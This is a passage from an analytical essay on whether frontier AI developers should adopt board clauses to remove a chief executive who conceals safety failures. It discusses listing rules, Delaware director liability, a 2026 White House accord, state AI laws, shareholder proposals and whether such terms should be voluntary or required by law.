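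Competition for chief executives probably matters less than in most industries, because founders still lead the best-known frontier developers. Altman, Dario Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all helped to start the companies they run. A board normally has its best chance to set the grounds for dismissal when it hires an outsider, which these companies have hardly ever done. The first planned succession at one of them would be a natural time to add a clause. An outsider could refuse the clause and work elsewhere, but would not have a founder's votes to block it.

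After Altman's dismissal in 2023, companies were more afraid of removing a leader than of being unable to remove one. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported two weeks later that businesses which had built everything on OpenAI's GPT-4 were looking for a second supplier. Anthropic could offer itself as the stable alternative. Its spokesperson stressed that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even once it had elected a majority of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said that "stability is a key". She also thought that something like OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic.

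Customers may also influence whether a company adopts a removal clause. A business that depends on one company's model may worry more about a sudden change of leadership than about a slow decline in safety, which it can't see. A clause that names an interim successor and requires existing services to continue would address much of that concern.

People who work on governance also carry ideas about it from one AI company to another. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy before she spoke with Anthropic. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was a member of Anthropic's trust in 2023. People like them can explain a structure that outsiders know only from its published terms, so a clause that worked at one company could reach another fairly quickly.

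### Listing rules and directors' liability

Stock exchange rules neither require nor forbid a safety-triggered removal clause. Because of its trust, Anthropic qualifies for Nasdaq's controlled-company exemption, which frees a company from the usual requirements that most directors be independent and that independent directors set executives' pay. The reason for the exemption is that a controlling owner can look after its own investment. That reason fits the trust badly because the trust has no financial interest in the company, but the exemption applies to it as it would to a founder or a parent company. The audit committee must still be independent.

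Nasdaq's voting rules make new voting structures easier to adopt before listing than after. A listed company may not issue stock that disproportionately reduces the votes of its existing public holders. A listed company that wanted to issue a share giving a guardian control of its board would have to show that the share did not have this effect. A bylaw that ends an executive's term after an adverse finding would not raise this problem, because it does not change stockholders' votes.

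Stock exchanges could quickly spread a removal rule among listed companies if a regulator told them to, as they did with clawback policies. The rule would not apply to OpenAI while it stayed private.

The threat of lawsuits pushes directors to monitor risks, but gives them little reason to add a penalty for the leader. Directors of Delaware companies can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let stockholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. After a similar claim about the 737 MAX, Boeing's directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

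A board can reduce this risk by setting up a safety committee and reading its reports. A precise trigger is less attractive to the board's lawyers, because if it is met and the directors keep the chief executive, a stockholder's lawyer has a dated document showing that they knew of a problem. A vague policy leaves less evidence. But courts also treat a working warning system as a sign of good faith, and directors who investigated a warning and recorded their reasons would be hard to sue. A clause that requires a review exposes directors to less risk than one that requires a dismissal they might later have to explain.

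### What governments have asked for

In September 2026, the US president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check its internal controls, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

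The accord comes close to the subject of leaders without reaching it. The published accounts mention no consequence for a chief executive who ignores the committee. A company could supply one itself:

> *If the Committee reports that the Chief Executive has failed to correct a Serious Finding within 60 days, the Board shall vote within 14 days on whether to remove the Chief Executive.*

The clause requires directors to hold a vote but leaves them free to vote as they judge best, so they would lose only the option of avoiding the subject.

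The companies that signed have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so both are still open for discussion. The meetings could also produce a model clause, as the G10's working group did for bonds. However, competitors that agree on the terms of their executives' employment may break antitrust law, so publishing an optional draft would be safer than having every company promise to use it.

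State laws mostly regulate what companies disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It places the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, but does not give the office power to remove AI executives. Illinois's SB 315 appears to add outside audits to similar requirements.

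California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have encouraged developers to have their safety practices certified by private organisations approved by the attorney general. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over harm. A certifying body under such a scheme could make a removal clause a condition of certification, but the bill did not require it to.

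None of these measures specifies when a leader must be removed, but they could make a contractual trigger for removal easier to write. A missed state deadline or a false statement in a required report leaves a public record that a review panel can use, and the company can't relax the deadline on its own. A clause tied to a legal duty can also use the law's definitions, so it needs less new wording.

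### Shareholder proposals and model clauses

Stockholders have mainly asked large technology companies for information about AI. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, 37.5 per cent of the votes supported a union federation's request for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The public record shows no proposal at a frontier developer for a clause that would trigger a leader's removal for safety reasons.

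Anthropic's new stockholders can't do much about this soon. Under the long-standing federal rule, an investor with $25,000 of a company's stock must hold it for a year before submitting a proposal, so someone who bought that amount at the listing would have to wait until November 2027. The founders could then use their 50.1 per cent to defeat any proposal, though a large vote in favour among the other holders could still embarrass the board.

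Pension and union funds have changed the rules on removing directors before. Until the mid-2000s, most American companies elected directors by plurality, so a candidate without an opponent could win with a single vote. The funds submitted dozens of proposals to require a majority. In 2006 Delaware changed its law to support the new rule and allowed irrevocable resignations from directors who fail to win enough votes. By late 2007 about two thirds of the companies in the S&P 500 had adopted some version of the rule. It has had less effect than the funds hoped, because boards have often refused the resignations of directors who lost.

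A stockholder proposal can also violate Delaware law. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw at the software company CA because it would have required the board to pay certain campaign costs even when directors' duties required them to refuse. A bylaw that ordered a board to dismiss the chief executive after every alarm could fail for the same reason, so it would be safer to require a review and then a vote.

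No published model covers the whole clause, but drafters could borrow parts of it from the National Venture Capital Association's model documents, which many American start-ups use. These give the chief executive a board seat, and the stockholders who sign the agreement promise to vote that person off the board if he or she leaves the post for any reason. This prevents a dismissed leader from staying on as a director. A law school or an investors' association could combine this wording with a definition of concealment, a review procedure and a duty to name an interim successor. That would lower drafting costs for the first company to adopt the clause, although it would not persuade a founder who dislikes it.

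### Leaving the terms to companies or requiring them

People who would leave these terms to companies can point out that nobody yet knows which version works. If a legislature had acted in early 2023, it might have copied OpenAI's nonprofit board, which failed within the year. Since then, OpenAI has relied on a committee that can stop releases, and Anthropic on a trust that others can overrule. A law could end this variety before anyone has learned from it. Companies could also easily satisfy a legal requirement with a friendly panel and a narrow definition.

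But outsiders learn little from these experiments because they are few and private. The companies also exclude from their negotiations most of the people a dangerous model could hurt.

That exclusion is the best argument for a legal requirement. A company that releases a reckless model keeps the revenue while strangers bear much of the risk, so its owners have too little reason to bind its leaders. Each company may also fear that adopting a strict clause alone would drive away investors or slow it down. A law binding every company would remove this disadvantage and the first user's costs. Euro area governments took this approach when they agreed to include collective action clauses in nearly all their new bonds from January 2013.

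Opponents of a requirement can reply that removing people is much harder than changing a bond. The state AI laws do not provide for inspectors like those bank regulators rely on, so a compulsory trigger would depend largely on the company's own alarms, many of which would be false. An official who could dismiss the head of an AI company might also use the threat for political ends, including against a leader who was more cautious than the government wanted. Political misuse is the more serious objection because better inspections would not prevent it. A law could reduce the danger by letting officials start a case but leaving the decision to a court.

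Fan and Nguyen propose a less demanding measure, a compulsory safety committee, partly because they think the companies' own structures are full of conflicts. Such a committee would still need the board to dismiss anyone.

States would also have trouble enforcing such rules. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs, including how it removes directors and officers, so California can't easily write removal rules for OpenAI or Anthropic, both Delaware corporations. Delaware could, but companies can reincorporate in another state. Wang and Binnie report that Musk moved Tesla to Texas after a Delaware court cancelled his $56 billion pay package (Delaware's Supreme Court later restored it), and that SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas. A binding requirement would therefore work better in federal law, which could also cover unlisted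 companies.

Congress could start by requiring disclosure, as it did after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company has had to state whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, why not. A similar rule for frontier developers could make each company state who can remove its chief executive for concealing a safety failure, by what vote, and who can cancel that power. Companies would still be free to choose their terms, and none would be forced to go first. The rule would have little effect on a founder who doesn't mind the publicity, but investors, staff and legislators could compare the companies' answers without piecing them together from leaked charters and court testimony.
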